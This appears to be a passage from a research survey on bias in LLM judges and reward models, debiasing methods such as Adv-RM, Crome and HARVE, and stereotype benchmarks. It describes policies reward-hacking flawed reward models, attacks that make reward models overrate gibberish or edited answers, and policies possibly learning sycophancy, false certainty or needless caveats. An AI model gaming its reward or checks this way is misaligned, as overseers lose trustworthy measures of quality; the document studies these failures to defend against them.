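*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared nine prompting and voting strategies on five judges. The largest bias was towards formatting. When two answers had the same content, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the formatted version 76 percentage points more often than the plain one. The gap was 40 to 72 points for three other judges and 10 for GPT-4o. Two people compared 30 of the pairs as a check on whether formatting simply makes answers easier to read. They preferred the formatted version 57% of the time, while the four more biased judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time.

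Asking for step-by-step reasoning narrowed Gemini's gap to 60 points and Claude Sonnet 4's from 68 to 49. It also raised Claude's accuracy on LLMBar from 74.0% to 87.0%. Combining this reasoning with a scoring guide and a second verdict with the answers in reversed order raised Claude's agreement with human preferences on ordinary conversations from 58.0% to 69.5%, but Claude's bias towards formatting grew slightly, to 73 points. A judge can therefore agree with people more often and still use the cue.

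Judging each pair of answers in both orders can also lower accuracy. In Soumik's version, the result is a tie when the judge's two verdicts differ. This is reasonable for close comparisons, but a tie is always wrong on LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better. GPT-4o's accuracy there fell from 73.4% to 62.3%.

Soumik calls position bias negligible in current judges, whereas Zhou and colleagues describe it as a persistent problem. The two tests measure different things. Soumik showed judges two identical answers and let them declare a tie, so they only had to notice that the texts were the same. Zhou and colleagues used answers of different quality. Moving the better answer to second place overturned 45.8% of Qwen3-8B's correct verdicts but only 9.6% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

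Developers with access to a judge's internal activations can edit them directly to reduce bias. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li et al., 2026) compares activations for the same answer with and without a cue, keeping the cases where the cue changed the score by a clear margin. The average difference gives a direction for that cue. Subtracting this direction from the activations while the judge processes a biased answer moves the score back towards its original value, and adding it to the activations for a clean answer reproduces the bias. Random directions of the same size had about a tenth of the effect. Each type of bias has its own direction, so a developer still has to construct examples of every cue.

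Another option is to correct the judge's confidence without retraining it. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) does this with a set of human verdicts. If a judge is on average 80% confident in the longer answer, but people prefer it in only 65% of those cases, the method lowers the judge's confidence for such pairs. It can also correct biases that nobody has named, if a numerical representation of the text contains enough information about the judge's errors. On five benchmarks, it reduced these errors and improved the judge's predictions. But the method defines bias as a departure from human preferences, so if people also favour longer answers for no good reason, it will preserve that preference.

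All of these corrections are risky when the cue predicts quality. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) studies cases in which longer answers are somewhat better, and finds that removing a judge's preference for length can make its rankings worse. Correction helps a strongly biased judge as long as the correlation between length and quality is no higher than about 0.60, but for a weakly biased judge the limit is 0.22. The paper recommends checking on 40 reference examples whether the preference is unjustified for the type of task, and correcting the judge only if it is.

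## Reward models tested by training other models on them

A language model trained on a reward model's scores (the policy) gradually shifts towards whatever the reward model overrates. A bias that barely affects the reward model's benchmark score can therefore end up in most of the policy's answers.

The usual goal of this training is a high average score, minus a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the starting model. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the policy that best meets this goal:

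$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the starting model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $R$ is the score. Suppose 1% of the starting model's answers contain an invented citation, the reward model scores these answers 0.5 points too high, and all answers otherwise score the same. With $\beta=0.1$, the odds of an invented citation rise by a factor of $e^5$, or about 148, and 60% of the trained policy's answers contain one. On a benchmark where 1% of the pairs involve such a citation, the same bias could lower accuracy by at most one percentage point.

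Benchmarks usually check only which answer gets the higher score, but the policy being trained also responds to the size of the difference. Two reward models that rank every pair identically can therefore produce different policies. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) got the top-ranked reward model on RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark, to score gibberish above answers from GPT-5.

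Lamparth and colleagues prove that results on a fixed set of answers can't show whether a debiasing method has removed the bias, led the policy to exploit a different cue, or lowered the true quality of the policy's answers. In one experiment, they trained Llama 3.2 3B against a leading reward model and subtracted points for length. The answers became shorter, but the policy expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended factual questions right. Neither change occurred without the length penalty. Length penalties are still used, for example in *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training language models.

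None of the 30 published debiasing methods that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed came with enough evidence to rule out the two bad outcomes. They recommend testing a method on at least two starting models and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy along with correctness.

### How researchers recognize reward hacking

A policy is hacking the reward when its score keeps rising but its answers stop improving or get worse. Detecting this requires a second measure of quality that plays no part in the training. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, used two set-ups. In the simulated one, a reward model with 70 billion parameters, called the gold model, labels the training pairs in place of human raters. Smaller reward models learn from those labels, and a policy trains against one of them. The gold model scores the policy's answers throughout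 training.

In the second set-up, the training pairs have human labels, and other models judge the policy's answers to 128 held-out prompts. The length of stable training is the number of steps for which the policy stays better than the starting model. This set-up is more realistic, but the judges may share the reward model's biases.

Best-of-N selection tests a reward model with less compute than training a policy on it. An unchanged language model writes N answers, and the reward model picks one. This can reveal a bias, but only among answers that the language model would already write, while training can move a policy much further from its original answers.

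### Adv-RM: searching for overrated answers

Bukharin and colleagues' method, Adv-RM, trains an attacker to write answers that a reward model overrates. It needs two reward models: the target $R_1$, and a second model $R_2$ that serves as a check. Both have their scores rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If $R_1$ rates an answer above its average for ordinary answers to the same prompt, the attacker earns

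$$R_1(x,y)-\lambda R_2(x,y)$$

and otherwise it earns much less. Bukharin and colleagues tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for $\lambda$. With $\lambda=8$, an answer that gets 1 from $R_1$ and −2 from $R_2$ earns 17, while one that gets 1.5 from both earns −10.5. The attacker therefore does best with answers that $R_2$ considers terrible and $R_1$ still considers better than average.

Strong disagreement between the two models takes the place of a human label. An attacker's answer enters the training data only if the quantity above is at least 1.96 standard deviations higher than is typical for ordinary answers. To check this rule, Bukharin and colleagues compared disagreement with the gold model's scores. The correlation was near zero (−0.05) among ordinary answers but −0.70 among the attacker's, so disagreement is a useful sign of a bad answer only when it is large.

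Each answer that passes the filter becomes the rejected answer in a training pair. The preferred answer is an ordinary one that $R_1$ rates above average. Bukharin and colleagues add about 1,000 such pairs to the original data, train a new reward model from scratch and attack it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer works.

They also attacked three leading reward models without retraining them. Human raters confirmed that the overrated answer was worse in 100% of the sampled pairs for one model, 83% for another and 79% for the third. One reward model gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, and another to text without punctuation. Automated judges spotted these failures less reliably. Llama 405B confirmed only 24% of the attacks on the reward model for which people confirmed 83%.

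With human-labelled training data, policies trained against the new reward model stayed better than the starting model for two to three times as many steps as policies trained against an ordinary reward model. Accuracy on RewardBench, an earlier version of the benchmark, rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, so most of the benefit would not have shown up on a fixed test.

In the simulated set-up, the policy's peak quality improved only slightly. A developer who could measure true quality at every step would therefore gain little, because they could stop ordinary training at its peak. The method is more useful to a developer who can't tell when quality has peaked.

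Adv-RM can't find answers that both reward models overrate. In the simulated set-up, the two models learned from the same data in a different order, so they probably share any bias in those data, such as a preference for long answers. Even so, the policy's answers lengthened much less than usual. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the policy worse, which Bukharin and colleagues attribute to a lack of variety in the attacker's answers. Two rounds also tripled the computing time, from 224 to 672 GPU-hours.

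### Crome: quality pairs and ties

Crome, the method in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, uses Gemini 2.0 Flash to list qualities that a reward model should reward, such as accuracy and relevance, and then to rewrite an answer so that one of them is better or worse. The reward model learns to prefer the better version.

Crome makes its tied pairs by placing the same two answers under an unrelated question. Neither answer addresses the new question, so a difference in length or polish should not affect the scores. These pairs guard against accidental changes to irrelevant features, and the developer can make the pairs without knowing which cues the reward model uses.

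Before training, Crome discards constructed pairs that an ordinary reward model already ranks confidently and correctly. The loss on the remaining data is

$$L=-\sum_{\text{ranked pairs}}\log\sigma(\Delta)\;-\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\text{ties}}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two scores, with the better answer first in ranked pairs, and $\sigma$ converts it into a probability. With $\lambda=1$, as in the experiments, a tied pair costs 0.69 if its scores are equal and 1.13 if they differ by 2 points. (The published formula has an extra minus sign in the second term, which would push tied scores apart, contrary to the paper's own description.)

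A reward model can probably recognize when neither answer fits the question, so it could learn to give equal scores in those cases and still prefer the longer answer when both are relevant. Another version of Crome avoids this problem by rewriting the worse answer to match the better one's content while keeping the worse answer's style. That version did best on reWordBench, which tests whether rankings survive changes such as paraphrasing or added irrelevant text. The version trained to give equal scores to answers paired with an unrelated question did best on RewardBench.

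A reward model based on Gemma 2 9B and trained with Crome scored 85.5% on RewardBench, up from 79.1% with ordinary training. RRM, an earlier method that adds comparisons with answers to other prompts, reached 83.5%. Much of Crome's gain came from questions about safety. On the "Chat Hard" category, which includes many attractive but wrong answers, Crome scored 65.8%, higher than ordinary training (58.9%) but lower than RRM (69.2%).

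For models that compare two answers directly, accuracy fell 19.8% from RewardBench to reWordBench with Crome and 21.5% with RRM. These drops are similar, so Crome's higher accuracy on altered answers comes mostly from its higher accuracy on the original ones.

In the best-of-N test, GPT-4 compared the answers chosen by Crome and by an ordinary reward model:

| Number of answers to choose from | Crome's choice better | Ordinary model's choice better | Tie |
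|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.1% | 13.9% | 58.1% |
| 8 | 34.3% | 17.2% | 48.4% |
| 16 | 39.9% | 20.5% | 39.5% |
| 32 | 44.8% | 21.9% | 33.3% |

The paper takes the widening gap as evidence that Crome handles rare cues better, since these become more likely to appear as N grows. But Crome wins about twice as often as it loses in every row. The gap widens only because there are fewer ties, so the ordinary reward model does not fall further behind as N grows. The paper did not train a policy against Crome, so it does not report how long training would stay stable.

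### Combining several kinds of attack

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, trained reward models on several kinds of altered answers at once. Some alterations are crude, such as typos and duplicated words. Others replace tokens using the model's gradients, which indicate the changes most likely to raise the score, or insert an unrelated sentence. None of these should improve an answer, so training adds a penalty whenever the altered answer scores higher than the original:

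$$w\,\max\big(0,\;R(x,\tilde{y})-R(x,y)\big)^2$$

Here $\tilde{y}$ is the altered version of $y$, and $w$ sets the strength of the penalty. There is no penalty when the altered answer scores lower, which makes sense for typos. Tamber and colleagues combine this with the method of Mądry and colleagues, which they apply to small changes in the numbers that represent each token.

A reward model with 3 billion parameters was tested by editing rejected answers for up to 512 steps to try to make them score higher than the preferred answers. The table shows how often this worked, with the average number of steps in brackets, counting failed attacks as 512.

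| Attack | Ordinary training | Combined training |
|---|---|---|
| Typos and word changes | 93.3% (98) | 62.7% (276) |
| Token swaps using gradients | 95.3% (94) | 64.7% (272) |
| Plausible word swaps (held out) | 99.3% (49) | 97.0% (83) |

The attack held out of training, in which a language model suggests replacement words that fit the context, still nearly always succeeded. Some of these successes may not show a flaw in the reward model, because dozens of plausible word swaps can change what an answer says. Inserting an unrelated sentence raised a preferred answer's score in 2.33% of cases after ordinary training and in 0.03% after combined training.

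Tamber and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B policies with ordinary and adversarially trained reward models of the same size. Gemini 3 Flash compared the policies' answers to 1,774 prompts, with each pair shown in both orders. The last column gives each policy's wins and losses against the one trained with the ordinary reward model, at $\beta=0.02$.

| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy | Loss on held-out pairs | Policy's wins / losses |
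|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.9% | 0.157 | – |
| Combined, medium strength | 67.8% | 0.154 | 46.1% / 39.9% |
| Combined, high strength | 67.1% | 0.158 | 45.8% / 38.9% |

Stronger adversarial training erased most of the accuracy gain seen at medium strength and left the reward model's loss slightly worse than ordinary training did. However, the policies trained with the two reward models did not differ significantly. Benchmark accuracy again did not fully reflect how useful a reward model's scores were for training a policy.

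The advantage over ordinary training is statistically significant but small. With $\beta=0.01$, the medium-strength version won 46.3% of comparisons and lost 42.6%. The policies also stayed closer to the starting model, which Tamber and colleagues interpret as less reward hacking. That is plausible because quality also rose, but they did not measure how many steps training stayed stable. A language model judged the comparisons, and the judge and the reward models may share a preference for certain styles.

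### Biases that remain in current reward models

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, four of them at or near the top of RewardBench 2. It tested for length bias using school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length and a much longer correct answer. An older model favoured the long answers. Several newer ones chose the wrong answer more often when the correct one was long. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think this may have caused the reversal. The same reversal occurs in the worked example with too many conflicting samples.

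All five models also gave lower scores to answers that expressed doubt. When the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. A policy trained on such scores could learn to sound certain regardless of how likely it is to be right. The order in which a text listed the possible answers also affected the models' scores, which correlated weakly with how closely an answer resembled the style of particular language models.

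To test for sycophancy, Fein and colleagues used only questions that the reward model answered correctly when the user expressed no opinion. When the user then suggested a wrong answer, the models preferred it in 24% to 63% of cases. The older model had the highest rate, at 63%, followed by one of the newer models at 58%.

They then tried to remove each bias without retraining. As in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, they found a direction for each cue in the model's activations, then removed each answer's component along that direction. This reduced the biases about length and doubt, and in three models it also reduced the bias about order. It did not solve sycophancy, because reducing agreement with users who were wrong also reduced agreement with users who were right or caused other losses. Gupta and colleagues found the same problem after consistency training.

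Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% before the correction and 69.3% to 70.1% after it. In a best-of-N test with 64 answers per math problem, removing the length direction raised accuracy only from 62.1% to 62.8%. Fein and colleagues did not train policies against the reward models, so it is unclear which of these biases a policy would learn and how strongly.

### HARVE: editing the scoring layer

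*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) also used constructed pairs without training on them. Its benchmark has 1,203 pairs of good and flawed answers, about two thirds of them on law, policy and compliance. In one pair, a tenant asks what to do about broken heating and mould, and the flawed answer resembles the good one but cites a made-up court case. Other flawed answers leave out part of a legal test or remove necessary caveats. Lawyers wrote or revised the good legal answers, GPT-5-mini produced flawed versions of about the same length, and law students reviewed them.

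A reward model's last layer multiplies its internal representation of an answer by a list of weights $w$ to get the score. For each of a model's three or four weakest categories, Liu and colleagues take the training pairs that it ranks wrongly and average the difference between the flawed and good answers' representations. This gives one direction per category. They then change the weights to

$$w_{\text{new}}=w-\alpha P w$$

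where $Pw$ is the part of $w$ that lies along these directions. At $\alpha=1$, movement along them no longer affects the score. But Liu and colleagues chose values between 1.10 and 2.50 for the eight models they tested. Along these directions, the new weights equal the old ones multiplied by $1-\alpha$, so at 2.50 the model penalizes the flawed pattern one and a half times as strongly as it used to reward it. This works well on a benchmark where the pattern always belongs to the worse answer.

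Liu and colleagues report that HARVE raised accuracy on the targeted categories by 21.1 points over the original models and by 13.7 points over the better of two fine-tuning baselines, but the individual results in their table average 24.0 and 16.6 points. They state that accuracy on the other categories rose for all eight models, but in their table it fell for three, by 0.4 to 1.9 points.

The fine-tuning baselines do not fairly test what training on constructed samples can do. They used 157 constructed pairs mixed with three or five times as many ordinary ones, whereas Adv-RM added about 1,000 constructed pairs and *OffsetBias* added several thousand. Fine-tuning also left the scoring layer frozen, and that layer is the only part that HARVE changes. Liu and colleagues used the same learning rate and schedule for all eight models but tuned HARVE's strength for each one.

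Training on the smaller mixture took only about 120 updates, and some models barely changed. The largest model's accuracy on its targeted categories rose from 73.2% to 73.6%, which suggests too little training rather than ineffective data. On another model, the better baseline raised accuracy from 67.9% to 84.5%, not far below HARVE's 90.3%. The comparison is reasonable for a developer who has few examples and wants a quick fix, but it is weak evidence against larger, better-tuned training.

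Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not train a policy against the edited models. That test matters because the edit penalizes the flawed patterns rather than merely ignoring them. Missing caveats were among the targeted flaws in all eight models, so a policy might learn to add unnecessary caveats to raise its reward.

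## Benchmark tests of social bias in language models

As with political bias, the cue in social bias is often hard to remove, because a sentence may make little sense without words such as "she" or "a person who uses a wheelchair". Researchers therefore compare how a model treats different groups in otherwise similar sentences. Much of the evidence on whether constructed samples reduce social bias comes from public collections of such sentences, known as stereotype benchmarks.

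### How the benchmarks score a model

Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021), in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, explain the benchmark StereoSet with a sentence about a housekeeper that ends in a blank. The candidates are "Mexican", which fits a stereotype, "American", which goes against it, and "computer", which makes no sense. If a model gives them probabilities of 3%, 2% and 0.01%, the item counts as one preference for the stereotype. The stereotype score is the share of items with such a preference, and the ideal is 50%.

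A model that chose at random would also get 50%. StereoSet therefore has a language modelling score as well, the share of items on which the model prefers a meaningful word to the senseless one. A combined score multiplies the two:

$$\text{ICAT}=\text{LMS}\times\frac{\min(\text{SS},\,100-\text{SS})}{50}$$

Here SS is the stereotype score and LMS the language modelling score. A perfect model gets 100 and a random one 50.

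A competent model can score the ideal 50% and still be biased, because the stereotype score ignores the size of each preference and opposite preferences cancel out. Such a model could even be strongly prejudiced on every item. Meade and colleagues warn that these benchmarks can show that a model is biased but not that it is unbiased.

CrowS-Pairs uses pairs of sentences that differ in a word or two, such as a claim that people who live in trailers are alcoholics and the same claim about people who live in mansions. Meade and colleagues compare the probabilities the model gives to "trailers" and "mansions". Those probabilities also depend on how often people write about living in either place, so a single pair is weak evidence of a stereotype. The benchmark is also small. It has only 105 pairs on religion, so a model without any preference would typically score about 5 points above or below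 50% by chance.

The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ) tests a model's answers instead of its word probabilities. In an item from *BiasFreeBench* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2025), a jogger and a wheelchair user share an office, and the model is asked which of them is productive. The text doesn't include enough information to tell, so the right answer is "unknown", but Llama 3.1 8B chose the jogger. BBQ also has items that do include this information, for instance by describing who got more work done. Without them, a model could get full marks by always answering "unknown".

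Small changes in format greatly affect the results. Xu and colleagues use only the unsettled items, name just the two people as options, and tell the model to choose one. They count an answer as free of bias if it goes against the stereotype or declines to choose, so tossing a coin would score 50% and always choosing the wheelchair user would score 100%. Qwen3-8B scored 50.3% in this format. *Self-Debias* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 95.2% for the same model on BBQ, probably because BBQ normally lists "unknown" among the options.

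### Swapping identity terms

Counterfactual data augmentation works well on a sentence such as "the doctor went to the room and he grabbed the syringe". Changing "he" to "she" is equally natural, and training on both versions weakens the link between doctors and men. Other swaps produce less plausible sentences. Meade and colleagues also swapped religious terms such as "church" and "mosque", which could produce a sentence about a priest saying mass in a mosque.

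*Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues, 2025) describes two further problems with swapping gendered words. "Her" corresponds to both "his" and "him", so a program that ignores grammar could turn "they thanked her" into "they thanked his". Swaps can also make historical sentences false, for example by calling George Washington "she". Such errors damage the part of the text that the training is supposed to leave intact.

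To test the method, Meade and colleagues continued the training of BERT, a model that fills in missing words, and GPT-2, which predicts the next word, on Wikipedia sentences with swapped terms. For another method, they also trained on Wikipedia but, instead of swapping terms, switched off random parts of the network more often than usual, a technique called dropout. The table gives GPT-2's stereotype scores, where 50% is ideal:

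| Benchmark and category | Original | Swapped terms | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, gender | 62.7% | 64.0% | 63.4% |
| StereoSet, race | 58.9% | 57.3% | 57.5% |
| StereoSet, religion | 63.3% | 63.6% | 64.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs, gender | 56.9% | 56.9% | 57.6% |
| CrowS-Pairs, race | 59.7% | 60.7% | 60.5% |
| CrowS-Pairs, religion | 62.9% | 51.4% | 52.4% |

The two methods end up within a point of each other in every row, and both show the large drop on religion, although only one of them involves swaps. The extra training on Wikipedia is the obvious explanation for most of the change. Dropout is itself meant to reduce bias, so it isn't a clean control, and the two methods differed more on BERT. Still, the result makes it hard to attribute GPT-2's improvement on religion to the swaps.

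Görge and colleagues criticize other studies for ignoring this effect. Some compare a model trained on debiased data with the original model alone, when they should also compare it with a model trained on the same data without the debiasing. Chua and colleagues included such a control model in their tests of hints.

Görge and colleagues also try to improve the data. They first remove sentences with strong stereotypes. Their program then leaves out sentences that mention years or political and historical topics, and swaps terms in the rest until the groups appear about equally often. A language model picks a suitable replacement in 80% of cases; otherwise, the program picks one at random for variety. A final step checks for grammatical and factual errors.

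Choosing the words to swap takes judgment. Human reviewers removed "manager" from the list of male terms because it can refer to anyone, and the list for middle age had only 19 words because few terms clearly belong to that group. Models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters that were fine-tuned on the cleaned text still did not consistently do better on bias benchmarks. Balancing the groups in a fine-tuning dataset may be too weak a signal to undo what a model has learned from a much larger body of text.

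### Adding context to the swapped sentences

Plain swapping can also damage a model's language ability. Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, attribute this to swapped sentences that differ too much from the model's original training text. They therefore have Llama 3 8B rewrite each swapped sentence with more context. Some rewrites are too difficult or unclear for the smaller model being debiased. To find them, the method samples several versions of each rewrite, groups those that mean the same thing, and measures how uncertain the smaller model is between the groups. It then drops the 30% of sentences with the highest uncertainty.

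| Model | Training | StereoSet stereotype score | Language modelling score | CrowS-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | None | 60.0% | 79.9% | 58.0% |
| | Plain swaps | 58.6% | 68.4% | 55.0% |
| | Swaps with context | 57.8% | 78.7% | 53.4% |
| GPT-2 | None | 63.2% | 77.5% | 51.5% |
| | Plain swaps | 57.3% | 69.6% | 50.0% |
| | Swaps with context | 56.1% | 75.3% | 50.8% |

The added context prevented most of the damage to language ability. Its effect on bias was much smaller, at about one point on StereoSet, and with BERT the advantage over plain swaps appeared only after about 75 passes through the data. The two versions also did about equally well when Parihar and colleagues measured the gap in how well the models identified occupations from men's and women's biographies. Without a model trained on rewritten sentences that had not been swapped, it is unclear how much of the remaining reduction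 in bias comes from the swaps.

The paper's comparison with other methods is less reliable. Its figures for two of them match those of Meade and colleagues, who measured a language modelling score of 91.0% for the original GPT-2, whereas this paper reports 77.5%. The paper also swaps the two methods' GPT-2 figures.

### Searching for revealing prompts

Swapping terms in ordinary text produces many sentences on which the model was never biased. Prompt search is closer to adversarial training because it targets the gaps the current model shows between groups. The approach goes back to Auto-Debias, which Guo, Yang and Abbasi introduced in 2022. Auto-Debias generates biased prompts automatically, so developers don't have to collect text for swapping.

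HEIMAT, the method in *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models*, is a current form of bias test. It starts with six sentence templates, which a language model other than the one being tested fills in. One prompt might describe someone who often appears in a hospital and leave the person's gender blank. If the model suggests "woman", it then lists related terms, such as "man" and "girl", in response to a second prompt. HEIMAT puts each term into the same sentence, leaves a different part blank, such as the person's job, and compares the tested model's predictions.

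The measure of the gap is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. With $p_i$ for the model's predictions when the sentence mentions group $i$, and $\bar p$ for their average over all $n$ groups, the training loss is

$$L=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_i\,\|\,\bar p\big)$$

Suppose the model completes the sentence about a man with "doctor" 80% of the time and "nurse" 20% of the time, and does the reverse for a woman. The average is 50% for each job, and the loss is 0.19. If training narrows the split to 55% and 45%, the loss falls to 0.005. It reaches zero when the predictions for the man and the woman are identical.

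A model could have a loss of zero without making good predictions, for example by completing every sentence with the same irrelevant word. The loss also penalizes differences that are harmless and true. The paper's example is that Christians are more likely than people of other religions to be in a church. It leaves distinguishing such facts from prejudice to future work.

HEIMAT lowered BERT's CrowS-Pairs score from 58.0% to 50.0% for gender and from 58.1% to 47.5% for race. With Auto-Debias, the scores were 54.9% and 65.1%. After HEIMAT, BERT's average on a set of language tasks fell only from 79.2 to 79.1. However, BERT had further training on each of those tasks before the test, and Meade and colleagues suspect that such training can restore abilities that debiasing has damaged.

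Comparisons with older methods again need caution. HEIMAT's paper gives GPT-2 a StereoSet gender score of 64.0% after term swapping, the same score that Meade and colleagues reported. But HEIMAT's paper lists the original model at 65.6%, while Meade and colleagues list it at 62.7%, so term swapping appears to reduce bias in the first paper and slightly increase it in the second.

The paper also shows how Llama 2 continued a sentence about a Black man. Before training, the model wrote that a white police officer killed him, and after training, it wrote that he had a serious accident and lay in a coma. The paper describes this as a weaker link between race and violence, but one pair of continuations can't establish that.

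### Effects on untrained categories

HEIMAT trained the models only on gender and race, so the other CrowS-Pairs categories show whether the effect spreads. The table gives the scores before and after training for three English models:

| Category | BERT | ALBERT | TinyBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic status | 59.9% → 54.1% | 60.5% → 63.4% | 68.0% → 41.3% |
| Nationality | 62.9% → 64.2% | 51.6% → 47.2% | 54.7% → 46.5% |
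| Religion | 71.4% → 43.8% | 59.0% → 50.5% | 31.4% → 33.3% |
| Age | 55.2% → 63.2% | 66.5% → 55.2% | 58.6% → 46.0% |
| Sexual orientation | 67.9% → 45.2% | 75.0% → 71.4% | 47.6% → 65.5% |
| Physical appearance | 63.5% → 58.7% | 46.0% → 58.7% | 47.6% → 49.2% |
| Disability | 61.7% → 58.3% | 86.7% → 75.0% | 56.7% → 48.3% |

Fifteen of the 21 scores moved closer to 50% and six moved away from it. The paper concludes that reducing prominent biases can also partly reduce related ones. Most of the results fit this conclusion, but only religion and disability improved on all three models. Some changes were large and harmful, such as TinyBERT's new preference for stereotypes about sexual orientation. Many of these categories contain few pairs, so some of the movement in both directions is probably due to chance.

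Measuring bias as distance from 50% can also hide a reversal. On CamemBERT, a French model, the nationality score fell from 62.5% to 37.9%. This counts as a slight improvement, although the model now prefers the anti-stereotypical sentence almost as strongly as it used to prefer the stereotypical one. The training targeted race, not nationality, but the race score fell from 53.0% to 41.7%, which is further from the ideal.

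Rani, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Open-DeBias*, report much stronger transfer. They add small trainable modules, called adapters, to a language model and leave the rest unchanged. They train five adapters, each on 500 BBQ questions about one category: age, gender, disability, religion or socioeconomic status. They then train a further layer to combine the adapters. When the text doesn't settle the question, training rewards "unknown" and pushes the model to give the remaining answers equal probability. For example, if the model gives "unknown" 60%, the jogger 30% and the wheelchair user 10%, the second part of the loss pushes the 30% and 10% closer together.

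The model, DeBERTa, was then right on 95% to 100% of questions about nationality, appearance, race and sexual orientation that the text did not settle. None of these topics were in the training data. An earlier debiasing method was right on 37% to 59% of these questions. DeBERTa was also right on 91% to 99% of the questions that the text did settle, so it was not always answering "unknown".

These categories are new, but every unsettled BBQ question has the same kind of right answer, so a model can do well on all the categories by learning to notice when information is missing. This useful skill carried over in part to a Korean version of BBQ. A multilingual model trained only on the English questions correctly answered 71% to 100% of the unsettled Korean questions in the four untrained categories, compared with 45% to 70% without the training.

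The skill has less to do with the associations that StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs measure. The StereoSet score of another model, RoBERTa, fell only from 56% to 55%. Its average distance from 50% on CrowS-Pairs fell from 17.6 to 9.8 points, but several preferences reversed. For example, its score on socioeconomic status went from 73.3% to 40.1%. DeBERTa's score on disability rose from 56.7% to 61.0%, although Rani and colleagues describe the scores as closer to 50% in all categories.

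### Good answers or preferences

Developers can train a model on good answers alone or on pairs of a good and a bad answer. *BiasFreeBench* (Xu et al.) compares the two approaches using examples from StereoSet. In one example, a physicist is getting ready for work. The good continuation describes a young woman with perfect vision, and the bad one describes an older white man with glasses. Supervised fine-tuning uses only the good continuation and makes it more likely, while direct preference optimization (DPO) uses both and makes the good one more likely relative to the bad one.

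The table shows the share of unbiased answers to the ambiguous BBQ questions. The last column is for the untrained model when it was told to think step by step and avoid bias.

| Model | Original | Good answers only | Preferences | Instruction only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.4% | 52.1% | 58.6% | 82.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 81.2% | 81.2% | 85.9% | 92.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 44.3% | 44.4% | 43.4% | 87.2% |
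| DeepSeek 7B | 53.9% | 46.3% | 60.8% | 61.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 46.8% | 43.8% | 53.5% | 96.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50.3% | 40.3% | 45.9% | 92.0% |

Training on preferences worked better than training on good answers for all but one model, though both Qwen models still did slightly worse than before training. It helped all six models in a separate test of longer conversations. Xu and colleagues suggest that pairing a bad answer with a good one teaches the model to tell them apart, while good answers alone only give it examples to imitate.

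Preference training also transferred better between categories. With preference training, gender examples alone worked about as well as all of StereoSet's categories, whereas supervised fine-tuning generalized best with all of them. Xu and colleagues suspect that the gender examples were of higher quality and also touched on other biases. However, most of the improvements were on Llama, and nearly all versions of the training made Qwen2.5 worse.

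The training examples may be partly to blame for the weak results. Nothing in the sentence about the physicist supports either description, and the good answer is the opposite stereotype. No example has "the text doesn't say" as the right answer, which is the response BBQ tests for. As with hints that are always wrong, such training could teach a model to reverse the cue instead of ignoring it. The scoring would not reveal this, because it counts every anti-stereotypical answer as unbiased.

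The benefit of instructions also depends on the question format. When Xu and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B to check its answer for bias, its score rose from 50.3% to 91.3%, but its BBQ score fell from 95.2% to 91.0% when Feng and colleagues told it to correct itself. An instruction to avoid bias may mainly remind a model that it can decline to choose, which helps most when the question is worded as a choice between two people.

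Xu and colleagues also tested the opposite approach, which trains a copy of the model on biased samples to give biased answers, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original model. On BBQ, Llama's share of unbiased answers rose from 52.4% to 82.8%, but the model's accuracy on a test of cause and effect fell from 94% to 60%.

### Training on injected bias in the reasoning

Models that reason before answering can start from a stereotype and then justify it. To study this, Feng and colleagues force the first step of the reasoning. In their example, a model comparing two candidates for chief executive has to begin with the claim that the job requires dominance, which favours the man. Untrained models produced words such as "wait" or "but" in 12% to 33% of cases, a sign that they might be reconsidering. They usually still reached the biased conclusion.

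Self-Debias, their method, trains a model to recover. In the first stage, Qwen3-8B learns from 10,000 BBQ questions with reasoning by GPT-4o. It practises answering them directly and correcting a biased response. The second stage compares a good and a biased continuation from the point where the biased reasoning begins:

$$r=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}$$

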